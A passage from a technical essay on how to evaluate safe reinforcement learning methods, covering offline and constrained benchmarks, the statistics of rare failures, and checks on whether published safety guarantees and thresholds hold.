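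The gain at a threshold of 1 suggests that much of the ordinary learner's poor performance came from actions with almost no similar observations. A fair test of SPIBB should therefore include a DQN that cannot choose such actions but otherwise follows its estimates. If this DQN did as well on average as SPIBB-DQN, copying the behaviour policy would matter mainly for the worst runs.

The 300 runs contain less information than 300 independent runs would, because they consist of 20 datasets with 15 trainings on each. The worst 10% is 30 runs, which could all come from two unlucky datasets. The dataset can make a large difference. On one preliminary dataset of 10,000 transitions, the ordinary learner averaged 1.7, compared with −0.5 in the main experiment. To measure failures across datasets, it is better to put the same effort into more datasets with one training each. A smaller set of repeated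 trainings can then show how much of the variation comes from the network's random starting point.

### Why less noise made caution less useful

In another experiment, Laroche and colleagues used the same behaviour policy to collect datasets of 10,000 transitions under different amounts of noise. With less noise, the behaviour policy landed closer to the target, so it was harder to improve on and SPIBB-DQN gained less. With a lot of noise, no policy could land accurately, but SPIBB-DQN still improved safely on the behaviour policy.

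The smaller gain has two possible causes. Less noise makes each observation more reliable, which reduces the need for caution. It also raised the baseline performance, leaving less room for any method to improve. The experiment changed both together. To separate them, the experimenter would have to know the optimum at each noise level and build a new behaviour policy equally far from it each time.

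The ordinary learner did very badly throughout this experiment, so noise was probably not the main cause of its failures. A network can overestimate an unfamiliar action even in an environment with no randomness.

### General offline benchmarks

D4RL, released in 2020, was for years the standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Its best-known tasks are simulated walking robots, with data from random, partly trained and expert policies. Ordinary deep learners often fail on the narrower datasets, so the collection can show whether staying close to the data helps. But scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, and a reader can't tell from a score of 60 whether the new policy beats the behaviour policy. The walking simulators are also deterministic, so they lack the lucky outcomes that mislead a learner on a noisy grid.

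NeoRL-2, from 2025, is closer to industrial records. Its seven simulated tasks include delayed effects, outside disturbances, safety constraints and data from very conservative controllers. NeoRL-2 reports that current methods often struggled to beat the behaviour policy, which makes it a good candidate for testing the floor condition. OGBench tests whether a learner can reach many goals using data without task rewards, so it is more useful for studying generalisation than safety. These collections usually report average scores and do not check a stated probability of failure. They have no shared cost limit for a trivial policy to meet, so the simple comparator to include is a policy that imitates the data.

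### Offline datasets with cost limits

DSRL adds a cost to each recorded transition, and the learner must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) compared nine methods on eight DSRL tasks, in which simulated robots run or circle within set boundaries. They divided each policy's cost by the limit, so a policy counts as safe if the result is 1 or below. Only their own method, O3SRL, met the limit on all eight tasks.

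A policy can meet the cost limit and still perform the task badly. On the task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, a method called CPQ counted as safe with a normalised reward of 0.00 and a cost of 0.00. Reward is scaled from the lowest to the highest return found for the task, so CPQ earned about the lowest return found. Imitating safe behaviour was usually not enough to meet the limit, as a learner that copied only trajectories within the limit still exceeded it on seven of the eight tasks.

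The averages can also hide unsafe policies. On a drone task, O3SRL's cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so three runs can produce those figures only if one policy's cost was about twice the limit and the others' were close to zero. A user who trained the method once could have received the unsafe policy. Each policy's cost was also an average over 20 episodes, so a rare, high-cost accident might not have occurred in any of them.

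The main comparison has no unconstrained learner, but O3SRL makes one easy to add. It trains on the reward

r − λ · (c − (1 − γ)κ),

where c is the cost, κ is the limit and λ sets how heavily cost counts. A bandit algorithm chooses λ from five values during training. Fixing λ at 0 removes the constraint. The underlying learner, TD3+BC, would still stay close to the recorded actions, so it would remain cautious about its estimates. An experimenter could test four versions, with and without the cost term and with and without the pull towards recorded actions. This would show how much safety comes from obeying the limit and how much from distrusting unfamiliar actions.

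Chemingui and colleagues prove that a version of O3SRL that averages the policies from all rounds of training approaches the best constrained solution. The version they tested returns only the last policy and performs ten small updates per round, so its good results on DSRL support the practical method but don't test the theorem.

The most recent work has a similar gap between theory and experiments. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims better results than strong existing methods across 38 DSRL tasks, but its theory covers only nearly deterministic environments. The method estimates the future reward and cost of possible actions, then takes the one with the highest estimated reward among those it expects to stay within the cost limit. In training, it keeps two estimates of each quantity and uses the lower one, which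 is cautious for reward but optimistic for cost. Retraining with the higher cost estimate would be a simple check on how much this choice affects safety.

### Online suites with constraints

In Safety-Gymnasium, simulated robots learn to reach goals without entering hazards, or to run without exceeding a speed limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster suite based partly on the same tasks. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It runs thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor, and reaches 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on three shared tasks. The full set of CRAX experiments took two weeks instead of nearly a year.

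Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods with PPO, a standard online method that ignored cost in this comparison. Each method trained for 500 million steps with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table gives average reward and cost for PPO and three of the safe methods. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward. PPOLag multiplies the cost by a weight that rises while the method exceeds the limit. FOCOPS restricts each change to the policy while keeping expected cost within bounds.

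| Task and level | PPO: reward / cost | PPOCost: reward / cost | PPOLag: reward / cost | FOCOPS: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, 1 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 27.1 / 10.2 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
| Reacher Reach, 1 | 205.9 / 84.8 | 82.6 / 19.8 | 100.2 / 23.9 | 149.4 / 24.6 |
| Point Circle, 1 | 127.0 / 45.0 | 103.8 / 11.9 | 89.9 / 25.3 | 88.7 / 32.5 |
| Humanoid Height, 1 | 5,230 / 20.2 | 3,874 / 15.0 | 2,793 / 6.4 | 2,564 / 6.4 |
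| Spider Lift, 3 | 15.6 / 135.9 | 17.5 / 115.8 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 1.3 |

On Point Goal, where a simple robot moves between goals in a field of hazards, PPOLag cut the cost by three quarters and reduced the reward by only 6%. On Reacher Reach, where a robot arm must avoid hazards, it reduced the reward by about half. These tasks are informative because the ordinary learner earns a good reward but clearly exceeds the cost limit.

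On Humanoid Height, where a robot must move forward while staying low, PPO, an ordinary learner that ignores the safety limit, met it anyway and earned more reward than any safe method. PPO met the limit in 3 of the 24 combinations of task and level. When this happens, the experimenter should lower the limit until the ordinary learner exceeds it, or drop the task from the comparison. Making a task much harder can also make it a poor test. When the robots had to learn from camera images, no method, including PPO, learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, so those results don't show how much reward a method gives up to stay safe.

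In Spider Lift at level 3, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Five of the seven safe methods earned almost no reward on this task, yet all five count as safe. Ranking methods by the share of tasks on which they stay within the limit therefore favours trivial policies, so each task also needs a minimum reward.

PPOCost, which uses a simple fixed penalty, was a strong comparator on some tasks. On Point Circle, it had a higher reward and a lower cost than PPOLag and FOCOPS. It did much worse at higher levels, where the penalty was often too weak. Ordinary training settings also affected the results. On the task of pushing a block to a goal, smaller policy updates raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81, above that of FOCOPS, and left its cost near the limit. A comparison at the original setting would have greatly overstated how much reward PPOLag's safety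 mechanism gives up.

CRAX measures safety by average cost rather than by the probability of harm. A policy that has no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 240 in the tenth averages 24, so it passes. On Point Goal, PPOLag counts as safe with an average cost of 24.9 and FOCOPS counts as unsafe with 25.1, but the difference is too small to matter. The randomness that Tomilin and colleagues describe is mostly in where goals and hazards appear. A real robot's wheels also slip and its motors respond late, so an experimenter should add such disturbances and repeat the comparison.

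Final costs also don't measure harm during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each learner's cost exceeded the limit, averaged over training and expressed as a fraction of the limit. On a task that restricts a humanoid robot's speed, P3O, which raises its penalty after violations, exceeded the cost limit by more than 100% on average, although its final policy was safe. Such violations would be serious on a physical robot, though harmless in a simulator.

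With 500 million steps of practice, a learner can discover most hazards by running into them. Online suites are therefore good for studying the trade-off between reward and cost, but results on them are weak evidence of whether a method is cautious when data are scarce.

### A bridge from small environments to large ones

By enlarging a solvable environment in steps, an experimenter can keep computing exact scores at much larger sizes. The environment needs a measure of distance between states, so that experience in one state is informative about nearby states. The randomly generated environments used earlier lack this because their transitions connect arbitrary states, so a network would have nothing to generalise from. A grid and a rounded version of the helicopter task are better choices.

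| Stage | True environment | Learner and its input | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 grid | Table, number of the square | None, so known results should reappear |
| 2 | 5 × 5 grid | Network, coordinates | Errors spread between states |
| 3 | 40 × 40 grid | Network, coordinates | Few states occur often |
| 4 | Rounded helicopter task | Network, position and velocity | More variables, and momentum |
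| 5 | Rounded helicopter task | Network, image or scrambled numbers | Distance between inputs becomes misleading |
| 6 | Continuous helicopter task | Network, position and velocity | Scores must come from sampling |

At stage 3, a move should still cover a fifth of the grid's width, so each move is now eight squares, and the noise should still cover the same share of the width. Otherwise reaching the goal takes eight times as many moves, and the experiment changes the planning horizon along with the number of states. The dataset should keep the same number of transitions. The ordinary table-based learner should also run on the larger grid, to show how much the network gains by generalising.

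For stage 4, rounding each of the helicopter's four variables to 20 values gives 160,000 states and 1.44 million state-action pairs. Always rounding to the nearest value would distort slow movements, so the simulator should choose between neighbouring values at random, with probabilities that preserve the average movement. The experimenter then treats the rounded task as the true environment, using it to generate the data and compute the scores. A computer can find the optimal policy for this task by repeatedly updating the value of every state. At γ = 0.9, each update reduces the remaining error by at least a tenth, so 132 updates reduce it by a factor of at least a million.

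The program scores a network exactly by computing its action probabilities in all 160,000 states, then computing the value of the resulting policy in the same way. Training and scoring should use the same discount factor. Laroche and colleagues trained with γ = 0.9 but reported undiscounted rewards, so a learner could score lower for correctly maximizing the discounted return.

In stages 2 to 5, the experimenter can also check the uncertainty estimate. For every state-action pair, they can compare the learner's estimate of the next step's value with the true one, then group the pairs by pseudo-count. If pairs with a pseudo-count of 5 have errors as large as pairs with a single real observation, a threshold of 5 provides much less protection than it appears to. Stage 4 would settle the question left open by the noise experiment, because the experimenter can compute the optimum at each noise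 level and build a behaviour policy for each level that is equally good relative to that optimum.

The experimenter should run all methods at every stage and choose their settings by the same rule. If SPIBB's advantage over the ordinary learner disappears between stages 1 and 2, the network is the likely cause. If it disappears only at stage 5, the pseudo-count probably depended on convenient coordinates. Before stage 6, the experimenter should also score several stage 4 policies by sampling and compare the results with their exact scores. If the two differ by more than chance allows, the evaluation program has an error that would also affect the continuous task, where there are no exact scores to check against.

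## Measuring failures that are rare

A safe method may be meant to prevent failures that occur in only one run in a hundred, and such failures have little effect on the mean. The lowest possible normalised score on the SPIBB grid is −2. If 1% of the learned policies score −2 and the rest score 0.80, the mean is 0.772, slightly higher than the mean of a method that always scores 0.77. Laroche and colleagues point out that RaMDP's high mean on this grid hid bad runs in the same way.

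### What counts as one run

The guarantee covers the whole procedure from dataset to policy, so every run needs a new dataset and a newly trained policy. Testing one policy for 100,000 episodes gives a very precise score for that policy, but it still counts as only one run.

A bad episode also doesn't necessarily mean a bad policy, since a gust of wind may make a good policy crash in one episode out of fifty. A bad policy may still get through most episodes unharmed. If crashes are the main concern, the experimenter can score each policy by its probability of crashing, but still has to run the method on many datasets to find out how often it produces a policy that crashes too much.

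If the experimenter trains m policies on each dataset, n runs in total are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs, where r is the correlation between the results of two trainings on the same dataset. The helicopter experiment's 300 runs, with m = 15, are worth about 125 independent runs if r is 0.1 and about 38 if r is 0.5. If the dataset fully determined the result, they would be worth only 20, the number of datasets.

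### Rate, size and activity

The failure rate is the share of runs that end more than ζ below the behaviour policy. It corresponds directly to the guarantee but treats a tiny shortfall the same as a disastrous one. CVaR accounts for the size of the losses. The table compares four hypothetical methods over 1,000 runs each, with ζ = 0, so any score below 0 is a failure.

| Method | Normalised scores | Mean | Failure rate | 1% CVaR | Runs that changed the policy |
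|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 in 990 runs, −0.1 in 10 | 0.494 | 1% | −0.1 | 100% |
| B | 0.5 in 990 runs, −5 in 10 | 0.445 | 1% | −5 | 100% |
| C | 0 in 900 runs, 0.5 in 60, −0.5 in 40 | 0.010 | 4% | −0.5 | 10% |
| D | 0 in every run | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A and B have the same failure rate, but B's failures are 50 times as large.

Method C satisfies a guarantee at δ = 0.05, yet 40% of the new policies it returns are worse than the behaviour policy. This can happen because the guarantee applies to the failure rate across all runs, including those in which C kept the behaviour policy. A user who receives a new policy from C would want to know about the 40%, so experimenters should report the failure rate among new policies as well as the overall rate.

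CVaR can also hide a rare failure because it averages over the worst runs. If, out of 100,000 runs, 999 of the worst 1,000 score 0.2 and the other scores −100, the 1% CVaR is still about 0.1. The 0.1% CVaR, which averages only the worst 100 runs, is about −0.8. Laroche and colleagues include the 10% and 0.1% CVaR for this grid in their appendix. It also helps to list the few lowest scores and examine what went wrong in those runs.

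For methods that make many small changes, the share of runs with any change at all is too crude. A better measure is

Σ_s d(s) · ½ Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)|,

where d(s) is the share of its time that the learned policy spends in state s. This is the average amount of probability that the method has moved from one action to another. In the earlier example with one state and four actions, it is 0.4 for SPIBB and 0.8 for the ordinary learner. If a method has a low failure rate and a value close to zero on this measure, it is mostly copying the behaviour policy.

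### How many runs are enough

With 300 runs, a 1% CVaR is the average of only three numbers, and one unlucky dataset could change it completely.

Seeing no failures is also weak evidence when there are few runs. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence,

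p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n for large n.

| Independent runs | Runs in the worst 1% | Upper limit on the failure rate after no failures | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Less than one | 63% | 97% |
| 20 | Less than one | 14% | 82% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.003% | Practically zero |

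Many deep learning experiments have only three to five runs. Three runs without a failure are compatible with a method that fails more than half the time.

The number of runs should depend on δ and on how close the method's true failure rate is likely to be to δ. At δ = 0.05, 59 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the method meets the target. But a method with a true failure rate of 4%, which also meets the target, has only a 9% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. The experimenter would need about 2,700 runs to have an 80% chance of showing, with the same confidence, that this method's failure rate is below 5%.

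When only a few runs fail, the usual formula of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works badly. For three failures in 300 runs, it gives an interval from −0.1% to 2.1%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could be almost three times the estimate.

In a small simulated environment, the experimenter can sometimes measure a rare failure with far fewer runs by forcing its cause to occur. Suppose a learner fails mainly when every observation of some action was lucky, and this happens in 0.4% of datasets. The experimenter generates 300 datasets that all contain the lucky observations, and the learner fails on 150 of them. Multiplying 0.4% by one half gives a failure rate of 0.2% from this cause. Estimating the rate as precisely with ordinary runs would take about 150,000 of them. This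 method measures only failures whose causes the experimenter has thought of, so it should supplement ordinary runs.

### How normalisation magnifies a loss

When the gap between the behaviour policy and the optimal policy is small, a trivial loss looks serious on the normalised scale. If optimal performance is 0.60 and the behaviour policy's is 0.56, a normalised score of −0.5 is a loss of only 0.02 (0.5 × 0.04). In an environment with one goal and γ = 0.95, that is the same as reaching the goal less than one step later. On the SPIBB grid, where the gap is 0.2, the same score is a loss of 0.1, or reaching the goal between five and six steps later.

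The choice of scale affects which runs count as failures. A tolerance of ζ = 0.02 corresponds to a normalised score of −0.5 in an environment where the gap is 0.04, and of −0.1 in one where the gap is 0.2. Applying the same normalised cut-off to both environments therefore means using two different values of ζ. It is better to count failures in the original units of return and use normalised scores only to show how much of the possible improvement a method achieved.

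Normalisation can also distort the CVaR when runs come from different environments. A loss of 0.02 becomes a score of −2 in an environment with a gap of 0.01, while a loss of 0.1 becomes only −0.5 in an environment with a gap of 0.2. The worst 1% of scores may then consist mostly of small losses in environments where the behaviour policy was already almost perfect. Computing the CVaR again from the unnormalised losses would show whether this has happened.

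### When scoring errors look like failures

When scores are estimates, even a fixed policy appears to have bad runs, as the behaviour policy did in the helicopter task. Laroche and colleagues tested each policy in that task for 10,000 steps. If a flight takes 20 steps and its return has a standard deviation of 3, the average over the resulting 500 flights has a standard error of about 0.13. Repeating this test many times on the same policy would give a 10% CVaR about 0.24 below the policy's true performance.

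Scoring errors can badly inflate the failure rate. With ζ = 0, a method that always returned the behaviour policy would appear to fail in half of its runs, because half of the measured scores would be below the true one. If ζ equals one standard error, the apparent failure rate is 16%, and if it equals three standard errors, about 0.1%. For ζ = 0.1 and returns with a standard deviation of 1, reaching three standard errors takes 900 test episodes per policy. (The experimenter must also know the behaviour policy's own performance precisely, but needs to measure it only once.)

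To check how much of a low CVaR is due to scoring errors, the experimenter can retest the lowest-scoring policies on new episodes. Their original average tends to be below the true CVaR of the runs, because some of them were only unlucky in the first test. Their new average tends to be above it, because they are not exactly the worst policies. The true CVaR should therefore lie between the two averages, apart from chance. If the averages are far apart, each policy needs more test episodes.

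The behaviour policy's CVaR curve is also a useful reference, if it is computed from the same number of episodes. The difference between a method's curve and this one is a fairer measure of the method than its curve alone. The correction is only approximate, since a learned policy's returns may be noisier.

### Bad luck in the data or a hard environment

When every run uses a new random environment, a failure may come from an unlucky dataset or from an environment in which the method usually fails. A pooled failure rate of 1% could mean that the method fails on 1% of datasets in every environment, or that it fails on every dataset in 1% of environments and never fails elsewhere.

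In the first case, every user faces the same small risk. In the second, most users are completely safe, but a few will get a bad policy however many times they collect new data. At δ = 0.05, the version of the guarantee that fixes the environment allows the first case but not the second.

Laroche and colleagues drew one dataset of each size for each behaviour policy in each of their 100,000 random environments, so their results can't show whether failures come from unlucky datasets or from particular environments. Drawing two such datasets in each of 50,000 environments would separate these causes without training more policies. If 1% of the trained policies failed and the risk were the same in every environment, both datasets would lead to failure in about five environments. If all the failures came from 1% of the environments, both datasets would lead to failure in about 500.

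With more datasets per environment, the experimenter can estimate each environment's failure rate and look for what the worst environments have in common, such as long routes or a rare action. Two hundred environments with 500 datasets each would give 100,000 runs and show clearly which environments are hard, but would cover fewer kinds of environment than the same number of runs spread over more environments. A sensible plan is to start with many environments and two datasets in each, then draw several hundred more datasets in the environments where both runs failed. The extra runs must not count toward the overall failure rate, because the experimenter chose those environments for their failures. For the same reason, the experimenter should estimate the failure rates of the chosen environments from the new datasets only.

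### Plotting failures against the amount of data

The Seldonian framework, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, extends the kind of guarantee used in high-confidence policy improvement to other undesirable behaviour. As *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) sets out, the user supplies one or more functions g_i that are greater than zero when a solution behaves in an undesirable way. The algorithm a, given the data D, must then satisfy

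P( g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ_i

for each function. The user has to be able to recognise undesirable behaviour but doesn't need to know which solutions would cause it. Safe policy improvement fits this form with

g(π) = ρ(π_b) − ζ − ρ(π),

which is positive exactly when the new policy falls more than ζ below the behaviour policy.

Each condition has its own limit, δ_i, on the probability of breaking it, so an algorithm can stay within every limit and still break at least one condition more often than any single δ_i allows. With five conditions at δ_i = 0.05, the probability of breaking at least one could be as high as 25%. The results of an experiment with several conditions should include how often a solution breaks at least one of them.

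*Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) evaluates algorithms by plotting three quantities against the amount of training data: the performance of the solutions, how often the algorithm returns a solution, and the failure rate. For a useful safe algorithm, the failure rate stays below δ for every amount of data, while the other two quantities rise as the data grow.

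The performance curve can mislead if it averages only the runs that returned a solution. With small datasets, these may be a few runs with unusually favourable data. An ordinary learner always returns a solution, so its curve averages all runs and the two curves aren't directly comparable. To correct this, the experimenter can give each run without a solution the behaviour policy's score, since that policy would stay in use.

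The framework covers ordinary prediction as well as reinforcement learning. An example from the University of Massachusetts uses the records of 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance exam scores. With so many records, an experimenter could treat the full set as the whole population, draw thousands of smaller training sets from it, and test each resulting model on the full set. This method doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because a record of one action doesn't show what another action would have led to. Measuring reinforcement learning failures over many datasets therefore usually requires a simulator.

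Sawarni and colleagues use similar measures in their experiments on policy learning with abstention, where the mistake rate is the failure rate at ζ = 0. They simulated people with five random characteristics, two of which determined the effect of treatment. The effect was positive for about half the people. Because they wrote the formula for the effect, they could compute whether each new policy was truly better than the existing one. They varied the noise and the gap between the existing policy and the best one, and used from 200 to 5,000 records. Over more than 2,000 repetitions at δ = 0.05, their method's mistake rate was at most 5%.

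The main text gives 100 repetitions per setting for each point on the charts, but the appendix gives 500, and the difference matters for judging this result. If a method's true mistake rate in some setting were 8%, it would have an 18% chance of a measured rate of 5% or less with 100 repetitions, and a chance below 1% with 500. A rate pooled over all the settings could also hide one setting in which the method makes too many mistakes.

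With 1,000 or more records, the abstention method did better on both improvement rate and average gain among accepted policies. Both figures are necessary because the average leaves out runs in which the policy didn't change. A method that changes the policy in only 20% of runs, with an average gain of 0.10 in those runs, gains 0.02 per run overall. One that changes the policy in 80% of runs, with an average gain of 0.05, gains 0.04 per run overall.

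### Comparing methods on the same datasets

Training every method on the same datasets makes comparisons much more precise, because a dataset that is difficult for one method is often difficult for another. If two methods' scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, the difference between them on one dataset has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − r)).

At r = 0.9 this is about 0.45σ, compared with 1.41σ for separate datasets, so the paired experiment needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

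Pairing helps with failures too. Suppose the ordinary learner fails on 200 of 10,000 datasets and a safe method fails on 150, with 140 failures in common. The 140 shared failures don't help show which method is safer. On the other datasets, the ordinary learner fails alone 60 times and the safe method 10 times. The difference of 50 failures is about six standard errors in a paired analysis (McNemar's test), but only 2.7 if the experimenter treats the results as separate samples.

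The experimenter can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two CVaRs, by resampling the results many times and measuring how much the difference varies. Each resample should draw whole datasets, keeping all the methods' scores and all repeated trainings on a dataset together. A bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. If a disaster happens in one run out of 1,000, an experiment with 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing it, and the bootstrap interval then won't reflect it.

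General advice on reinforcement learning experiments needs some adjustment for safety tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This gives a stable estimate of typical performance from few runs, but it discards the worst runs, which a safety test needs to measure. If 1% of runs fail, the interquartile mean is the same whether they score −2 or −1,000. The paper's performance profiles are more suitable because they plot the share of runs that score above each possible value, so the experimenter can read off the failure rate for any ζ.

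*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) discusses tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that would contain a stated share of all runs. A confidence interval for the mean narrows as runs accumulate, even if the method's results vary wildly, whereas a tolerance interval continues to reflect that variation. With 299 independent runs, the experimenter can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all runs would score no lower than the lowest one observed, whatever the shape of the distribution.

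Testing many combinations makes false discoveries likely. An experiment with 21 settings of a method and ten dataset sizes allows 210 comparisons with the ordinary learner. If the methods were equally good, about ten of these would still favour the safe method at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which Sawarni and colleagues used for their five candidates, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Here it raises the required difference to about 3.5 standard errors, so detecting a difference of the same size takes about 4.5 times as many runs as a single comparison would. Choosing one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory is usually more efficient.

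Whether an experiment needs a correction for multiple tests depends on the claim. A claim that a safe method beats the ordinary learner at one or more of ten dataset sizes needs the correction, because any of the ten comparisons could produce a win by chance. The correction is unnecessary for a claim that the method's failure rate is below δ at all ten sizes, as long as the method passes a separate 5% test at every size. If the true rate is δ or higher at even one size, the method has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten tests.

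## Checking whether the guarantee holds and is of any use

An experimenter should check separately whether the proof of a method's guarantee is correct, whether the learned policies stay within the bound, and whether the bound rules out any bad policies at the amount of data tested. A method can have a low failure rate in an experiment even if its proof is wrong, and a correct proof may establish a guarantee too weak to be useful.

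### An assumption that fails with a single action

Soft-SPIBB limits changes to the behaviour policy with a budget ε in each state, like the softened version of SPIBB that did best among the restricting methods on Wet Chicken. In Soft-SPIBB, however, making an action less likely uses up the budget too:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

The error bound e(s, a) is again proportional to 1/√N(s, a). Nadjahi and colleagues call the method "provably-safe" in their abstract, and their main text adds that the guarantee holds "under some assumptions". The important assumption is that there is a constant κ, smaller than 1/γ, such that for every state-action pair

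Σ_{s′, a′} P(s′|s, a) · π_b(a′|s′) · e(s′, a′) ≤ κ · e(s, a).

The left side is the average error bound at the next state-action pair. At γ = 0.95, it can be at most 1.053 times the bound at the current pair. The proof needs this limit because an error in a later step also affects the value of the current action. If errors grow by less than a factor of 1/γ per step, discounting shrinks them faster than they grow, and their sum stays bounded.

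Scholl and colleagues refuted the assumption with a very small environment. The starting state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Suppose n is 4 and the dataset contains 100 visits to the starting state, followed by 25 visits to each final state. The error bound is proportional to 1/√100, or 0.1, at the starting state and to 1/√25, or 0.2, at each final state. The bound doubles in one step, far more than the assumption allows.

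An uneven split makes the average error even larger: it is 0.22 with 40, 30, 20 and 10 visits. More data don't help, because the average error at the n final states is always at least √n times the error at the start. No discount factor makes the assumption true in every environment. Two final states break it at any γ above 0.71, and at a lower γ it breaks when there are enough final states that √n exceeds 1/γ.

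This example shows that the theorem's condition can fail, not that Soft-SPIBB is dangerous. With only one action there is only one policy, so the algorithm can't do worse than the behaviour policy here. When the condition fails, the theorem doesn't establish whether the algorithm is safe or unsafe.

The assumption might still have held in ordinary environments, so Scholl and colleagues also checked it on the random environments from the original study. At discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of behaviour policy and dataset for which it held at every state-action pair, and the benchmark uses 0.95. This check is more useful to experimenters than the counterexample, and it is easy to repeat. Anyone who knows the true transition probabilities can compute both sides of the inequality for every pair. Experimenters should do this before claiming that a conditional guarantee applies.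 Citing earlier work is not enough, since Simão and colleagues had repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe.

Even if the assumption had been true, the guarantee would have been useless at the settings tested. The loss it allows includes the term

(1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − κγ)) · ε · V,

where V is the largest possible value of a state. At γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, this is 15,600εV. Nadjahi and colleagues used ε = 2 in their main comparison, which allows a loss 31,200 times as large as the largest possible value.

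### The repaired version

Nadjahi and colleagues also proved a theorem that doesn't need this assumption. It covers any policy whose average estimated action value is at least as high as the behaviour policy's in every state. Soft-SPIBB meets this condition if it stops after one round of improvement.

Scholl and colleagues found a gap in this proof too. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of independent observations, but applies it to values computed from the maximum-likelihood model, which are not such averages. Their repaired algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, averages the returns observed after each visit to a state-action pair and requires the new policy to be at least as good as the behaviour policy according to those averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest absolute return.

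The repaired theorem still requires independent returns. In Wet Chicken's single long trajectories, two visits a few steps apart share most of the rewards that follow them. Using only visits at least 100 steps apart would make the returns nearly independent, because rewards that late are discounted to less than 1% of their value. But this would discard most of the data. An experimenter who uses all the visits should say that the theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment.

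### The threshold that SPIBB's proof requires

The original SPIBB has a proof that doesn't depend on either of these assumptions. In the form given by Wienhöft and colleagues, the loss with probability at least 1 − δ is at most

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ),

minus whatever improvement over the behaviour policy the maximum-likelihood model predicts. Here N is the count threshold N∧. The predicted improvement is unknown before the run, so a user who wants to choose N in advance has to leave it out. Squaring both sides and solving for N gives

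N = 32 · V² · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²).

The logarithm equals |S| · ln 2 + ln(2|S||A|/δ), so the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. The factor 2^|S| is there because the proof allows for an action that could lead to any state.

For Wet Chicken, with 25 states and five actions, Scholl and colleagues chose ζ = 8, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95. They took V as about 20, after shifting the values so that they centre on zero. The logarithm is then 25.85 and the rest of the formula is

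32 · 20² / (8² · 0.05²) = 80,000,

so the threshold is about 2.07 million observations of each state-action pair. Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95, so they probably entered the confidence level where the error probability belonged. Their printed formula also lacks the square on V, although their number includes it. A reader who used the formula as printed would get a threshold of about 103,000, which is 20 times too low. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* prints a related formula without the square on ζ. It takes a few minutes to recompute a published threshold, and an experimenter should do so before relying on it.

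Even if the behaviour policy visited all 25 states equally, a dataset would need about 2.6 billion steps to contain 2.07 million observations, in each state, of every action that the policy takes only 2% of the time. The resulting guarantee would still be weak, because it would allow a loss of 8 from the behaviour policy's score of 29.8. That leaves 21.8, only slightly above the 20.7 that a uniformly random policy scores.

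The tuned thresholds in the performance experiments were only 7 to 10. At the Wet Chicken threshold, N = 7, the bound allows a loss of about 4,350, although returns there lie between 0 and 80. The threshold would have to be about 149,000 to rule out even a policy that earns nothing. SPIBB therefore improved on the behaviour policy in those experiments with a threshold about 300,000 times lower than the one that makes the guarantee meaningful. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of their test of the bounds because it would never change the behaviour policy at the higher threshold.

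### Bounds that no run broke

For that test, Scholl and colleagues chose settings that gave meaningful bounds on Wet Chicken. The behaviour policy acted at random 20% of the time and scored 29.5. They ran Adv-Soft-SPIBB with ε = 0.01. This allows a loss of at most 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8, so it guarantees a score of at least 21.5.

The experiments used two versions of the error bound. The first comes from Hoeffding's inequality and depends only on the number of observations. The second comes from an inequality by Maurer and Pontil and also uses the variance of the observed returns. The second version is smaller when returns vary little, but larger when there are very few observations.

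The third method was DUIPI, for which ξ = 2.33 corresponds to 99% confidence if the values are normally distributed. The table gives the guaranteed minimum and the 1% CVaR over 10,000 runs.

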